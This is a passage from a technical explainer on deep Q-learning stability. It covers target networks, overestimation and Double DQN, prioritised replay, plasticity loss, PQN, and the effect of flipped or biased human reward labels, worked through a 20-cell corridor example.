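This result makes the method look better than it is, because the penalty pulls w towards zero, which happens to be the correct weight. Suppose instead that leaving the first state has a reward of −9.8 and each step in the second has a reward of 0.2. Ignoring p, the correct values are then 10 and 20, so the correct weight is 10. With λ = 2, the weight converges to about −8.9, which is further from 10 than an untrained weight of zero, and the two states get values of about −9 and −18.

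### When target networks do stabilise learning

On Baird's example, a target network alone prevents divergence. *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (2022) explains that the features there can represent any set of values, so the regression can match every target exactly. Each copy to the target network then shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, as it would with a table. The same paper gives another example where the target network fails, and gets a general guarantee only by also truncating the estimates (capping their size). Even that guarantee allows for whatever error the features make unavoidable.

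Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, prove convergence for Q-learning with a target network and a ridge penalty. Their theorem needs the following:

- The Q-values are weighted sums of fixed features. The features don't duplicate one another, and their overall size is below a certain bound.
- Both networks' step sizes shrink over time on a suitable schedule, and the target network's shrink faster. The online network therefore has time to get close to the solution of the current regression before the targets move much. This is called a two-timescale method.
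- The target network moves by soft updates, and the program pulls weights back if they leave a large ball around zero. It applies one limit to the online weights before they enter the average and a slightly larger one to the target network.
- The policy that collects the data changes smoothly with the Q-values, and it always leaves every state and action reachable.

Under these conditions, the weights converge with probability 1 to the only solution of the penalised equations inside the ball. The policy that collects the data can be very different from the greedy policy the agent is learning about, whereas most earlier proofs required the two to be similar. DQN wouldn't meet the conditions even without its neural network. For example, it has no ridge penalty, and its ε-greedy rule switches abruptly when two Q-values change order.

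The theorem guarantees convergence to the penalised solution, which can be poor, as the example with values of 10 and 20 shows. But a penalty can also help. Zhang and colleagues tested another two-state problem, where the features can't represent the correct values exactly. Without a penalty, the solution's error became arbitrarily large when one state made up about 71% of the training data. A penalty of 0.02 or 0.03 kept the error bounded, but 0.01 was too small.

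They also ran their method on Baird's example without the penalty, and it still converged, while standard methods without a target network diverged even with a mild penalty. They leave open when the penalty can be dropped. It is sometimes needed, since the Tsitsiklis and Van Roy example diverges without it.

Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, drops the penalty and the limits on the weights and studies when the plain method reaches the exact solution. The analysis assumes fixed, non-duplicating features, a fixed mix of training data that includes every state and action, and a constant learning rate below an explicit limit. It mainly covers a version without sampling noise, in which each update uses the average over all transitions.

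Lee's condition concerns the worst-case growth of errors. The best action in the next state can change as the Q-values change, and each choice of best actions gives a different rule for computing the next error from the current one. The joint spectral radius is the fastest long-run growth rate that any sequence of these rules can produce. If it is below 1, the error shrinks to zero from any starting point.

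Lee computes this number for two extremes, one where the program copies the weights after every update and one where it solves each regression completely before copying. If the first extreme passes the test, copying after every update converges. If the second passes, all sufficiently long copy intervals converge, as do soft updates with a sufficiently small positive τ. Intervals in between must be tested separately, even when both extremes pass. A result above 1 doesn't prove that a particular run will diverge, because that run may never follow the worst sequence.

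When both states are trained equally often, the original two-state example fails the test at both extremes of the copy interval. Failing the test means divergence here because, with one action and one weight, the error follows a single rule. Lee's formula gives a growth factor above 1 for every copy interval in between and every allowed learning rate.

A longer interval between target updates can also cause divergence. Suppose the second state's feature is −2 instead of 2, and we train only on the first state. Raising w now lowers the target, so small updates with no delay bring w towards zero. But fitting w fully to a frozen target gives w = −1.98w⁻, so the weight changes sign and nearly doubles in size at every copy. Lee notes that such cases are easy to find.

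A follow-up, Lee's *Geometrically Averaged Hard Target Updates for Linear Q-Learning* (2026), replaces the single copy interval with a weighted average over all possible intervals. Changing one setting moves the method gradually between the two extremes, and near each extreme the method has the same guarantee as that extreme.

### Stable targets and recent targets

Q-learning with a table converges without a target network, so Lee's formulas for that case show how much delayed targets slow learning. At γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1, the worst-case error shrinks by 1.0% over ten updates if the targets are always current, and by 0.65% if the program copies the table every ten updates. With 10,000 updates between copies, the error shrinks by only 1% per copy.

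Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026), in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, try to recover some of this lost speed without changing the targets. For each sampled transition, their program computes the usual target and the target that the online network would give, and uses the second only to check the first.

For example, suppose the usual target is 0.5 above the current Q-value. If the online network's target is 0.9 above it, the two agree on the direction and the usual one is the more cautious, so the transition gets the full alignment score of 1. If the online target is only 0.3 above, the old target probably overshoots, and the score is

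0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6

where 0.2 is the gap between the two targets. If the online target is 0.2 below the current value, the two disagree on the direction, and the score is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.7) = 0.22. The program draws twice as many transitions as it needs and trains on the half with the highest scores. The idea is that the next copy would probably undo the other updates anyway.

The researchers tested this on ten Atari games chosen to predict the median result over the usual 57. They added it to double DQN, the variant that corrects for overestimation, and didn't retune any settings. The best score improved on eight of the ten games, with a median gain of 38% (95% confidence interval 4% to 99%). They also measured the area under the learning curve, on a scale where 0 means never better than random play and 1 means reaching the top score at once. The average rose from 0.174 to 0.323, and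 training took about 3% longer. Doubling the batch size alone had little effect, so the gain doesn't come from using more data.

The gain was smaller, from 0.640 to 0.705, on six simulated control tasks with a different algorithm that uses soft updates, and performance fell slightly on one task. The test most relevant to the delay used four simplified Atari games. When Pleiss and colleagues made the copy interval ten times longer, plain DQN's average fell from 0.292 to 0.226, while the average for the version with alignment scores barely changed (0.420 to 0.411). Selecting the transitions with the *lowest* alignment scores cut performance by 72% relative to plain DQN, so the choice of transitions matters.

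However, the method changes the mix of training data, which can do harm in the two-state example. Suppose the target network's weight is 1 and the online weight has risen to 1.1. For the first state, the usual target is 0.88 above the current value and the online target is 1.08 above, so the score is 1. For the second state, the two targets are 0.22 and 0.02 below the current value, so the score is only 0.1. The program would keep transitions from the first state and discard those from the second, which push w down. If it discarded all of them, the growth per copy could approach 98% instead of 19%. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no formal guarantee against harmful changes to the data mix, but they saw no sign of training collapsing onto a few states in their experiments.

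### What remains unproved for deep networks

The theorems of Zhang and colleagues and of Lee assume fixed features. A deep network learns its features, so the values corresponding to the 1 and the 2 in the example change during training, and a mix of data that was safe at first may become unsafe later, or an unsafe mix may become safe. The regression between copies is also harder to analyse. With linear features it has one solution, but Kang points out that a neural network can have several local minima, so the targets no longer determine where the weights end up. Even with a rule for choosing among the minima, slightly different targets might produce very different networks.

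Some convergence results go beyond linear features. Asadi and colleagues prove convergence for a broader family of value functions and losses, provided that the loss responds more strongly to the online weights than to the target weights. The two-state example does not meet this condition. *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (2023) also allows nonlinear functions, under assumptions about their smoothness. But Kang argues that the assumptions needed for neural networks go far beyond what anyone can check in practice, and *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) still describes the behaviour of Q-learning with function approximation as not fully understood.

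Making the estimates more flexible complicates the proofs, but it can also help the values converge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* adds one more learnable number, u, to the two-state example, so that the estimates become w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). Errors in the first state now push u up as well as changing w. As u grows, the ratio of the two estimates approaches 1 (at u = 100 they are 101w and 102w), so raising the first no longer raises the second by twice as much. The values appear to diverge at first, then reverse and converge to zero. The paper's tests of 336 settings of the algorithm on 57 Atari games showed a similar rise and recovery in many runs.

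## 336 settings of the algorithm on 57 Atari games

For *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, Hado van Hasselt and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, trained hundreds of variants of DQN to see how often Q-values diverge on tasks that nobody had built to make them diverge. Each part of the triad comes in degrees. An agent bootstraps less if it adds up several real rewards before using an estimate. A larger network computes values more flexibly. Drawing some stored transitions more often than others makes the training data more off-policy. The researchers varied all of these and tested six hypotheses:

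1. Q-values rarely grow without limit in deep Q-learning.
2. Bootstrapping from a separate target network reduces divergence.
3. Correcting for overestimation reduces divergence.
4. Waiting more steps before bootstrapping reduces divergence.
5. Larger networks diverge less, because they can keep the values of different states apart, more like a table.
6. Favouring some transitions in replay increases divergence.

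The results supported all of these except the fifth.

### An upper limit as a test

The 336 settings combine four ways of computing the target, three choices for the number of steps before bootstrapping (1, 3 or 10), four network sizes and seven replay schemes. Each setting was run three times on each of the 57 games, for a total of 57,456 runs. Each run lasted about 20 million frames, which is just under four days of play and a tenth of the original DQN's training. This is too short to reach the best scores but long enough to show how the values behave.

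During each run, the researchers recorded the largest absolute Q-value. They kept DQN's reward clipping and its γ of 0.99, so correct Q-values still could not exceed 100 in absolute value. Soft divergence means that Q-values pass this limit but do not grow forever. A network could therefore overestimate the Breakout values of about 23 by a factor of four without counting as divergent.

Q-values never grew without bound, in the sense that no run produced the error value that computers return when a calculation fails. They often rose above a million, but usually fell back below 100 later.

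The first of these findings is weaker than it looks, because the training method limited how far the weights could move. Van Hasselt and colleagues used Adam, which rescales each step so that a weight moves by roughly the learning rate at most (here 0.0001), however large the error is. A run had about 1.2 million updates, so a single weight could move by about 120 in total. Even the weight in the two-state example would have stayed around that size instead of overflowing. A deep network's values can still reach the millions because it multiplies weights from several layers. The fall back below 100 is better evidence that deep networks recover, since Adam doesn't force it.

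### Why the largest estimate is usually too high

Q-learning uses the largest Q-value in the next state in its target. If those Q-values contain errors, the largest is likely to be one whose error is positive, and the resulting upward bias is called overestimation.

If every action in a state is equally good and each estimate has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), each estimate is right on average, but the largest one is too high on average. The average excess is about 1.03 with four actions, the fewest in any Atari game, and about 1.82 with 18, the most.

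Bootstrapping then passes the bias back to earlier states, where it adds up. Suppose every state has four equally good actions and errors of this size. Each target includes the next state's bias, b, plus a further 1.03, both discounted, so the bias settles where

b = 0.99 × (b + 1.03)

which gives b ≈ 102. That is above the limit of 100 even if the correct values are all zero. Real errors aren't independent from state to state, so this is an extreme case, but it shows how modest errors can produce soft divergence.

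*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* proves that if m actions are equally good, and the errors in their estimated values average zero with a mean square of C, the largest estimate is too high by at least √(C / (m − 1)). For four actions and C = 1, that is 0.58. The proof holds whether or not the errors are random, so they can come from chance events in the game, a network that fits badly or, when people supply the rewards, inconsistent ratings.

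If every value had the same bias, the agent's choices wouldn't change, but in practice the bias differs between states and actions. Bootstrapping spreads these differences, so the agent can end up preferring the wrong states.

### Double Q-learning

The standard correction dates from 2010, when van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, proposed learning two sets of Q-values. Call them A and B. For each transition, a coin toss decides which set to update. When it is A's turn, A picks the best next action and B supplies the value of that action:

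y = r + γ · Q_B(s′, a\*), where a\* is the action with the largest Q_A(s′, a)

Suppose four actions are each worth 10. Value function A's estimates are 9.6, 11.2, 10.1 and 9.1, and value function B's are 10.4, 9.8, 9.5 and 10.3. Q-learning with A alone would use A's highest estimate, 11.2. Double Q-learning picks the second action because A's estimate for it is highest, but uses B's estimate, 9.8. B has learned from different transitions, so it probably doesn't share A's error. Double Q-learning can also underestimate when the actions differ in value, because A's highest estimate will sometimes belong to an inferior action, and B's estimate for that action is then likely to be below the value of the best one.

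Double DQN, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* introduced, gets a similar effect without training a second network. The online network picks the action and the target network supplies its value:

y = r + γ · Q(s′, a\*; θ⁻), where a\* is the action with the largest Q(s′, a; θ)

The paper compares DQN and Double DQN on the original 49 games with the same settings. DQN's value estimates were too high on all 49. On two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell as its estimates rose sharply, while Double DQN was much more stable. Double DQN raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7% of the human tester's. In a harder test, which started the agents from positions that a human expert had reached, it raised the median from 47.5% to 88.4%.

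The gains were uneven. Road Runner rose from 233% to 617%, but Centipede fell from 63% to 21%, and Breakout dropped slightly, from 401 points to 375. The biggest percentage gains can also come from small changes in score. Double Dunk rose from 17% to 397% on a gain of about 12 points, because only 3.1 points separate random play from the human score. Overestimation isn't always harmful either, since DQN played Pong almost perfectly despite it.

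The target network is not a very independent check on the online network, because it is an older copy of it. Just after each copy is made, the two are identical and Double DQN reduces to ordinary Q-learning. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*, returned to the original idea and trained two Q-functions that bootstrap from each other. This reduced overestimation further and beat Double DQN overall across 57 games without adding any settings to tune. Two separate networks and a single network with two sets of outputs both worked, but the single network performed more reliably, even though its two Q-functions share most of their weights.

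### Four targets compared

Unlike plain Q-learning, Double DQN corrects for overestimation and takes its values from a frozen network. To separate these effects, van Hasselt and colleagues added a variant, inverse double Q-learning, that only corrects for overestimation.

| Target | Network that picks the next action | Network that supplies its value |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Online | Online |
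| Target Q-learning (as in DQN) | Target | Target |
| Inverse double Q-learning | Target | Online |
| Double Q-learning (as in Double DQN) | Online | Target |

Soft divergence occurred in 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning and 33% of those with inverse double Q-learning, so the correction alone nearly halved the rate. The rate was about 10% with double Q-learning, which also takes its values from the frozen copy. Double Q-learning and target Q-learning were the two most stable methods. The target network therefore makes soft divergence much less common in practice, even though it can't prevent divergence in the two-state example.

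These rates average over every combination of the other settings, including some that few designers would choose, so they are useful for comparing methods but don't predict how often an ordinary DQN will diverge. The experiments also refreshed the target network more often than the original DQN did, every 625 updates (2,500 actions) instead of every 10,000 updates.

### Multi-step returns

A multi-step return adds up n real rewards before it uses an estimate:

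y = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ · max over a′ of Q(sₙ, a′)

Setting n = 1 gives the usual one-step target. Increasing n had the largest effect in the study. Plain Q-learning showed soft divergence in 94% of runs with one-step targets and in 21% with ten-step targets.

Part of the reason is that the estimate has less weight in the target, since 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.90. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two-state example with equal training needs 19-step targets to converge. A more important reason may be that the agent takes a maximum only once every ten steps, so overestimation builds up less. In the calculation that gave a bias of 102, ten-step targets reduce the bias to about 10.

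Longer returns are noisier because they include more chance events. When they come from a replay buffer, the rewards after the first action also depend on what an older policy did next. If that policy made a good move and then blundered, the good move gets a low target. Van Hasselt and colleagues' version doesn't correct for this.

### Larger networks

The largest network in the study had eight times as many units in each hidden layer as the smallest. With plain Q-learning, soft divergence rose from 53% of runs with small networks to 67% with larger ones. With double Q-learning, the rate stayed at about 10% for every size.

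An experiment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* suggests why. It fitted curves to correct values at a few sampled states. A more flexible curve hit all the samples, including some that a less flexible one missed, but it was further off between them, so the largest of ten such estimates was even more inflated. If larger networks behave the same way, they should make overestimation worse in plain Q-learning and have less effect when double Q-learning corrects for it, which fits the rates.

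### Prioritised replay

Prioritised replay favours transitions with large TD errors, on the idea that the network has more to learn from them. The probability of drawing transition k is

p_k = |δ_k|^α / (the sum of |δ|^α over the whole buffer)

where δ_k is the TD error from the last time the program used the transition, or from when it entered the buffer. The setting α (alpha) controls how strong the preference is. With α = 0, every transition is equally likely. If one transition has an error of 4 and another has an error of 1, the program draws the first twice as often at α = ½, four times as often at α = 1 and 16 times as often at α = 2.

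This changes the mix of training data, so the program can compensate by making smaller updates on the transitions it draws more often. It multiplies each update by

(1 / (N · p_k))^β

where N is the number of transitions in the buffer. At β = 1 the correction cancels the preference completely, and at β = 0 there is no correction. The study used 0 and 0.4. For a transition that the program draws four times as often as under uniform replay, β = 0.4 multiplies each update by 0.57, so its total influence is about 2.3 times the uniform level instead of 4.

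Stronger prioritisation raised the rate of soft divergence from 52% to 77% with plain Q-learning and from 2% to 23% with double Q-learning. Leaving out the correction made the rate up to 10% higher, mostly at the larger values of α. These results agree with the two-state example, where the mix of updates determines whether the values diverge. Prioritised replay has another weakness when people supply the rewards, because a mistaken reward can cause a large TD error, so that its transition is drawn more often.

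### Unstable values and low scores

Settings that kept the Q-values below 100 usually scored better. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared the median score across the 57 games with the median of the largest Q-values. Runs with one-step targets often had huge Q-values and low scores. Ten-step targets gave more realistic Q-values and better scores, while setting α to 1 or 2 made both worse.

The inflated values may not have caused all of the bad play. Ten-step targets also pass rewards back faster, which would help in a short run even without divergence. Larger networks scored better despite having the most inflated values under plain Q-learning. Some plain Q-learning runs played fairly well with values around 1,000, presumably because the values still ranked the actions in roughly the right order.

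The best of the 336 settings combined ten-step targets, the second-largest network and uniform replay with plain Q-learning, which uses no target network. Luck may have contributed to its score, since it was the highest of so many. Still, it shows that an agent can work without a target network if something else keeps the values under control.

### Overfitting to early data

A network can learn badly even when its Q-values stay within the limit. An agent's first transitions come from a nearly random policy, and it may train on them far more than on later ones. If the buffer holds the whole run, the program draws a transition collected 1% of the way through training about 6.6 times as often in total as one collected halfway through. *AltNet* (2025) uses the term "primacy bias" for agents' tendency to overfit to early experiences in a way that hinders later learning.

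In 2019, *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* had already demonstrated overfitting to stored samples by varying the number of updates. Stopping the updates early improved performance, but the stopping rule relied on information that a real agent wouldn't have.

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, tested a more practical remedy, which is to give all the networks new random weights every 200,000 steps. They trained soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns Q-values from a replay buffer and also learns a separate policy, on three simulated tasks: a humanoid walking, a four-legged robot running and a two-legged walker running. They added random noise to the agent's observations or actions, and in some runs they also reset the networks. A reset network can learn from early and late transitions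 together, without having already trained more on the early ones.

These resets improved the final scores on the two harder tasks but not on the two-legged walker. Averaged over the tasks, their relative advantage grew as the observations became noisier, as one would expect if overfitting to early samples stops the noise from averaging out. However, on the humanoid task the advantage disappeared at the highest noise level, and when the actions were noisy, resets helped but their advantage didn't grow with the noise. The experiment had no noise in the rewards, so it is only indirect evidence about inconsistent human ratings.

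### Loss of plasticity

A network can also lose plasticity, its ability to learn new targets. This is a particular problem for Q-learning because its targets keep changing.

Bordne and Biedenkapp measured plasticity directly. At intervals they took the network's current outputs, shifted each one by a random amount between −1 and 1, and trained the network for a fixed number of steps to match the shifted values. Plasticity is the share of the initial error that this training removes:

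plasticity = (error before − error after) / error before

If the squared error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the network's plasticity is 0.8. If it falls only to 0.4, the plasticity is 0.2. Since the new targets are always close to the current outputs, the test is about equally hard at every stage of training.

The networks lost the most plasticity early in training. Noise sped up the loss of plasticity on harder tasks but could help preserve it on easier ones. In the most difficult noisy settings, the networks failed mainly because their Q-values diverged, not because they gradually lost plasticity. The two problems are connected, since earlier work cited by Bordne and Biedenkapp found that training on very large targets severely damages plasticity.

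Reusing stored data many times can expose a similar problem on Atari. In *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Palenicek, Henaff and colleagues (2026) trained C51, a relative of DQN that predicts a distribution of possible returns, on 26 games. C51 improved as the update rate rose from DQN's usual one every four actions to two per action, levelled off up to four per action, and then got worse. At four updates per action, it had more dormant neurons (units that hardly respond to any input) than any version that rescales the outputs inside the network. At DQN's usual buffer and batch sizes, two updates per action would use each transition 64 times instead of eight. This limit matters to designers who pay for human ratings, because they have a good reason to reuse them heavily.

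Researchers disagree about how well they understand the cause. In December 2025, *AltNet* described it as unknown. In April 2026, *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* derived two causes from a theory in which every update changes the loss and so starts a new task. It also proposed a remedy called Sample Weight Decay. In October 2026, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues still wrote in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that nobody had clearly identified the causal mechanisms. They found that the amount of randomness in the policy has a significant effect in PPO, an algorithm without a replay buffer, so stale data can't be the only cause.

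Most remedies either restart parts of the network or constrain its weights. A full restart erases what the agent has learned, which would be frustrating for a person in the middle of training it. *AltNet* describes a method that keeps several networks and resets them one at a time.

### Q-learning without a buffer or a target network

Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) removed both the replay buffer and the target network in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*. Their algorithm, the parallelised Q-network (PQN), relies on layer normalisation, which takes one layer's outputs for a single input, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. This limits the overall size of the features reaching the last layer, whatever mix of data the network trains on. Features of unequal size helped cause the divergence in the two-state example.

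Gallici and colleagues prove that Q-learning with layer normalisation and a penalty on large weights converges without a target network, even off-policy. The proof covers a network with one hidden layer and shows that some width is sufficient, but not what that width is. It assumes that the weights stay within bounds and that the distribution of training data is fixed. As with the earlier theorems, the values the algorithm converges to can be wrong. On Baird's counterexample, most of the stabilising effect came from normalisation, and the penalty made little difference by itself.

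PQN repeats three steps:

1. It plays many copies of the game in parallel for a short stretch, with ε-greedy actions.
2. It computes a target for each action, starting from the end of the stretch and working backwards.
3. It updates the network on minibatches from this stretch, sometimes more than once, and then discards the data.

The parallel games provide some of the variety that DQN gets from its buffer, and the data come from the current policy instead of many old ones. The targets are a blend of multi-step returns of different lengths:

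R_t = r_t + γ · [ λ · R_{t+1} + (1 − λ) · max over a′ of Q(s_{t+1}, a′) ]

This is the one-step target when λ (lambda) is 0, and when λ is 1 it adds up all the real rewards to the end of the stretch before bootstrapping. On ten Atari games, a λ of 0.65 worked best and was clearly better than 0.

On the same ten games, PQN outscored Double DQN after the same number of frames, using 780,000 updates instead of 12.5 million. It also outscored PPO and trained in one hour instead of 2.5. On the full set of 57 games, it reached human level on 40 and did worst on games that need a lot of exploration. PQN trained about 50 times faster than Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN, but needed an extra 100 million frames to match Rainbow's median score.

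Much of PQN's advantage is therefore speed. When Gallici and colleagues added a replay buffer of a million transitions, PQN reached the same final score but took about six times as long, probably because fetching random samples from 30 gigabytes of memory is slow.

Gallici and colleagues preferred layer normalisation for PQN because batch normalisation, which uses averages over many inputs, could lower scores on Atari. Palenicek and colleagues later traced much of this problem to the use of averages from past batches, which become outdated as the network and the agent's behaviour change. When they used averages from the current batch throughout, PQN reached a final normalised score of 4.59 on 26 games, compared with 4.14 with layer normalisation. With a different loss function, both methods scored about 4.67. They also tested C51, which has a buffer and a target network. Its performance over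 the course of training was 48% of the plain version's with outdated averages and 154% with current ones.

Other researchers now build on PQN. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) redesigns PQN's image-processing layers. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) uses PQN as the value-based method in a study of agents that learn one task after another.

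It isn't clear how many parallel games PQN needs. Gallici and colleagues found that it can learn with a few but clearly benefits from more. *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) found no significant gain in performance from adding more, only mild improvements in some measures of how the network learns. The number matters when a person supplies the rewards, because one person can't watch many games at once. PQN would also discard each of the person's ratings after a few updates. A reward model would ease both problems by scoring every game without asking the person again.

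## A 20-step corridor with noisy, late and missing rewards

A small example makes it easier to follow wrong, late and missing rewards through the DQN update. It is a constructed example: nobody ran it, and its figures come from arithmetic. A corridor has 20 cells in a row. The agent starts in cell 1 and steps forward or back each turn, and the episode ends when it steps out of cell 20. (A step back from cell 1 leaves it where it is.) A person judges every step, giving +1 for a step forward and −1 for a step back. With γ = 0.99, walking straight through has the return

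1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 18.2

The two actions are often close in value. In cell 20, a step forward is worth 1, and a step back is worth −1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 0.97, because the agent then collects two rewards for walking out again. Stepping forward is therefore better by only 0.03, compared with about 0.36 in cell 2.

### Flipped rewards

Suppose the person presses the wrong key 15% of the time, at random. A step forward now gets an average reward of 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, and a step back gets −0.70. The variance of each reward rises from zero to 1 − 0.70² = 0.51.

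All the averages shrink by the same factor, so the correct Q-values do too. The return from cell 1 falls from 18.2 to 12.7, and the gap in cell 20 falls from 0.03 to 0.02. The ranking of the actions doesn't change, so an agent that averaged enough judgments would learn the same policy.

In practice, the agent may not average enough judgments. A table with a learning rate of 0.1 keeps a running average of recent judgments, and the flips alone give that average a standard deviation of about 0.16, eight times the gap in cell 20. If both Q-values have independent errors of this size, the agent ranks the wrong action higher about 46% of the time. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes the same problem in general terms and adds that the agent's poor choices then make its data less informative.

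DQN has some built-in protection, because it clips TD errors at 1. If the estimate for leaving cell 20 is around 0.7, a wrong −1 produces an error of −1.7, which counts as only −1. The estimate q settles where the two pulls balance:

0.85 · (1 − q) = 0.15 · 1

This gives q = 0.82, which is closer to the true reward of 1 than the plain average of 0.70.

Kobayashi (2026), in *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error*, goes further and shrinks updates toward zero when a large error is probably noise. The method learns a policy alongside its values, so it isn't a DQN. On two simulated robot tasks it stayed fairly stable under three kinds of disturbance, including noisy rewards, but Kobayashi pooled the three, so the benefit for noisy rewards alone isn't known. A surprising reward may also be real, and Kobayashi acknowledges that leaving out data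 in this way could slow learning.

### Unequal flip rates

People don't necessarily make both kinds of mistake equally often. Let p₊ be the probability that a deserved +1 becomes −1, and p₋ the probability that a deserved −1 becomes +1. A step that deserves r then gets, on average,

(1 − p₊ − p₋) · r + (p₋ − p₊)

As before, the rewards shrink. But every judged step also gains p₋ − p₊, whatever the agent did.

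| Trainer | p₊ | p₋ | Average for a step forward | Average for a step back | One step each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | −0.70 | 0 |
| Lenient | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.90 | −0.50 | +0.40 |
| Strict | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.90 | −0.40 |

With the lenient trainer, a step back and a step forward bring a net gain and return the agent to where it was. This is a positive cycle, so the agent gains more reward each time it repeats it. In cell 20, leaving is worth 0.90 and pacing back and forth forever is worth about 19.6, so the best policy under these rewards is never to leave. If p₊ and p₋ add up to 0.30, p₋ needs to be only about 0.011 higher than p₊ for pacing to beat leaving.

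The strict trainer's mistakes make leaving more attractive, which does no harm in this corridor but could make the agent end an episode too soon in other tasks. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, tested flipped rewards on CartPole, a game where the agent earns +1 for each step it keeps a pole upright, up to 200 steps. DQN averaged 187 steps when they flipped 10% of the rewards to −1, but only 17 when they flipped 70%. With 70% flipped, the average reward per step is −0.4, so the best policy is to drop the pole quickly, which probably explains the low score.

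If the flip rates are known, a program can correct for them. For rewards of ±1, Wang and colleagues' formula amounts to

corrected reward = (observed reward − (p₋ − p₊)) / (1 − p₊ − p₋)

For the lenient trainer, +1 becomes 1.14 and −1 becomes −1.71, which returns the averages to exactly 1 and −1. With this correction, DQN averaged 186 steps on CartPole at the 70% flip rate. Averaging the noisy rewards without correcting them generally didn't lead to the best policy, because averaging removes the variance but leaves the offset.

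Wang and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning with corrected rewards converges to the correct values, but the correction increases the variance. When each reward has a 15% chance of being flipped, the variance rises from 0.51 to 1.04, and their upper limit on the data needed is about twice as high as without noise. As p₊ + p₋ approaches 1, the variance grows without limit. DQN's reward clipping would turn corrected rewards of 1.14 and −1.71 back into 1 and −1. Dividing all the corrected rewards by 1.71 before clipping avoids this.

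Estimating the rates is harder. Wang and colleagues collect repeated rewards for the same state and action, treat the most common one as the truth, and count how often the others occur. This assumes that each state-action pair has a single true reward. The method should also fail when most labels are wrong, so it is odd that DQN with estimated rates scored 189 on CartPole at a 70% flip rate. For language models that learn from right-or-wrong rewards, *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) instead estimates one pair of rates from a small calibration set. A designer could do the same with a few hundred steps that several people have checked carefully.

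Results from language models may make flipped rewards look less dangerous than they are for a DQN. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a model to write code and reports a peak score of 0.892 with both error rates at 5% and 0.869 with both at 30%. But the peak was 0.781 even at 50%, where the labels carry no information, so good labels had little room to help. Most settings also had only one run. The training method compares several answers to the same prompt, which cancels any constant added to all their rewards, whereas a Q-learner collects that constant at every step.

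A constant offset can do harm even when it can't change the length of an episode. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added noise with an average of +1 to every reward. SAC, the algorithm with separate values and policy, got worse on two of three simulated robots. One of these, HalfCheetah, has fixed-length episodes, so the agent can't have got worse there by prolonging episodes to collect more rewards. The value estimates swung widely early in training, which may explain the decline.

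### Inflated values and mislabelled steps in the buffer

Flipped rewards also feed overestimation. A formula from 1993, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* quotes, gives the size of the effect. If the errors in m Q-values are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the target is too high by up to

γ · ε · (m − 1) / (m + 1)

Errors spread between −0.28 and 0.28 have the standard deviation of 0.16 calculated above, and with two actions they raise each target by up to 0.09. Over the 19 bootstrapped steps from cell 1, this adds up to about 1.6 above the correct value of 12.7. The real excess would be smaller, because the formula assumes that the two actions are equally good, and they differ more near the start of the corridor. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) found in a small test problem that noisier rewards raised the estimates,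 and raised them more when the actions had similar values. Double DQN reduces this bias but doesn't identify the wrong labels.

Prioritised replay gives the wrong labels more influence. Suppose the values have settled at the averages for even flips of 15%. A correctly labelled step forward has a TD error of 1 − 0.70 = 0.30, and a mislabelled one has an error of −1.70. If the program draws transitions in proportion to the size of their errors (α = 1), the mislabelled 15% make up half of all draws. Fully correcting for the uneven sampling keeps the average at 0.70, but with no correction it falls to 0.41, ignoring error clipping.

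*Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), which introduced the method, warned that TD errors can be a poor guide when rewards are noisy. *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further, saying that replaying transitions with nothing to learn from can leave the agent unable to solve the task. *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (Panahi, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) found a more limited problem. In a 50-cell corridor with a noisy reward at the end, a network estimated the values of a random policy. The noise hurt the performance of a simplified version of prioritised replay, but the full version, which corrects for uneven sampling and mixes in uniform draws, was robust. When the agent had to choose its own actions, no prioritised version consistently beat uniform replay, so a designer with noisy labels loses little by using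 uniform replay instead.

Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, keep the priorities but change what they measure:

priority = ½ · log(1 + E / A)

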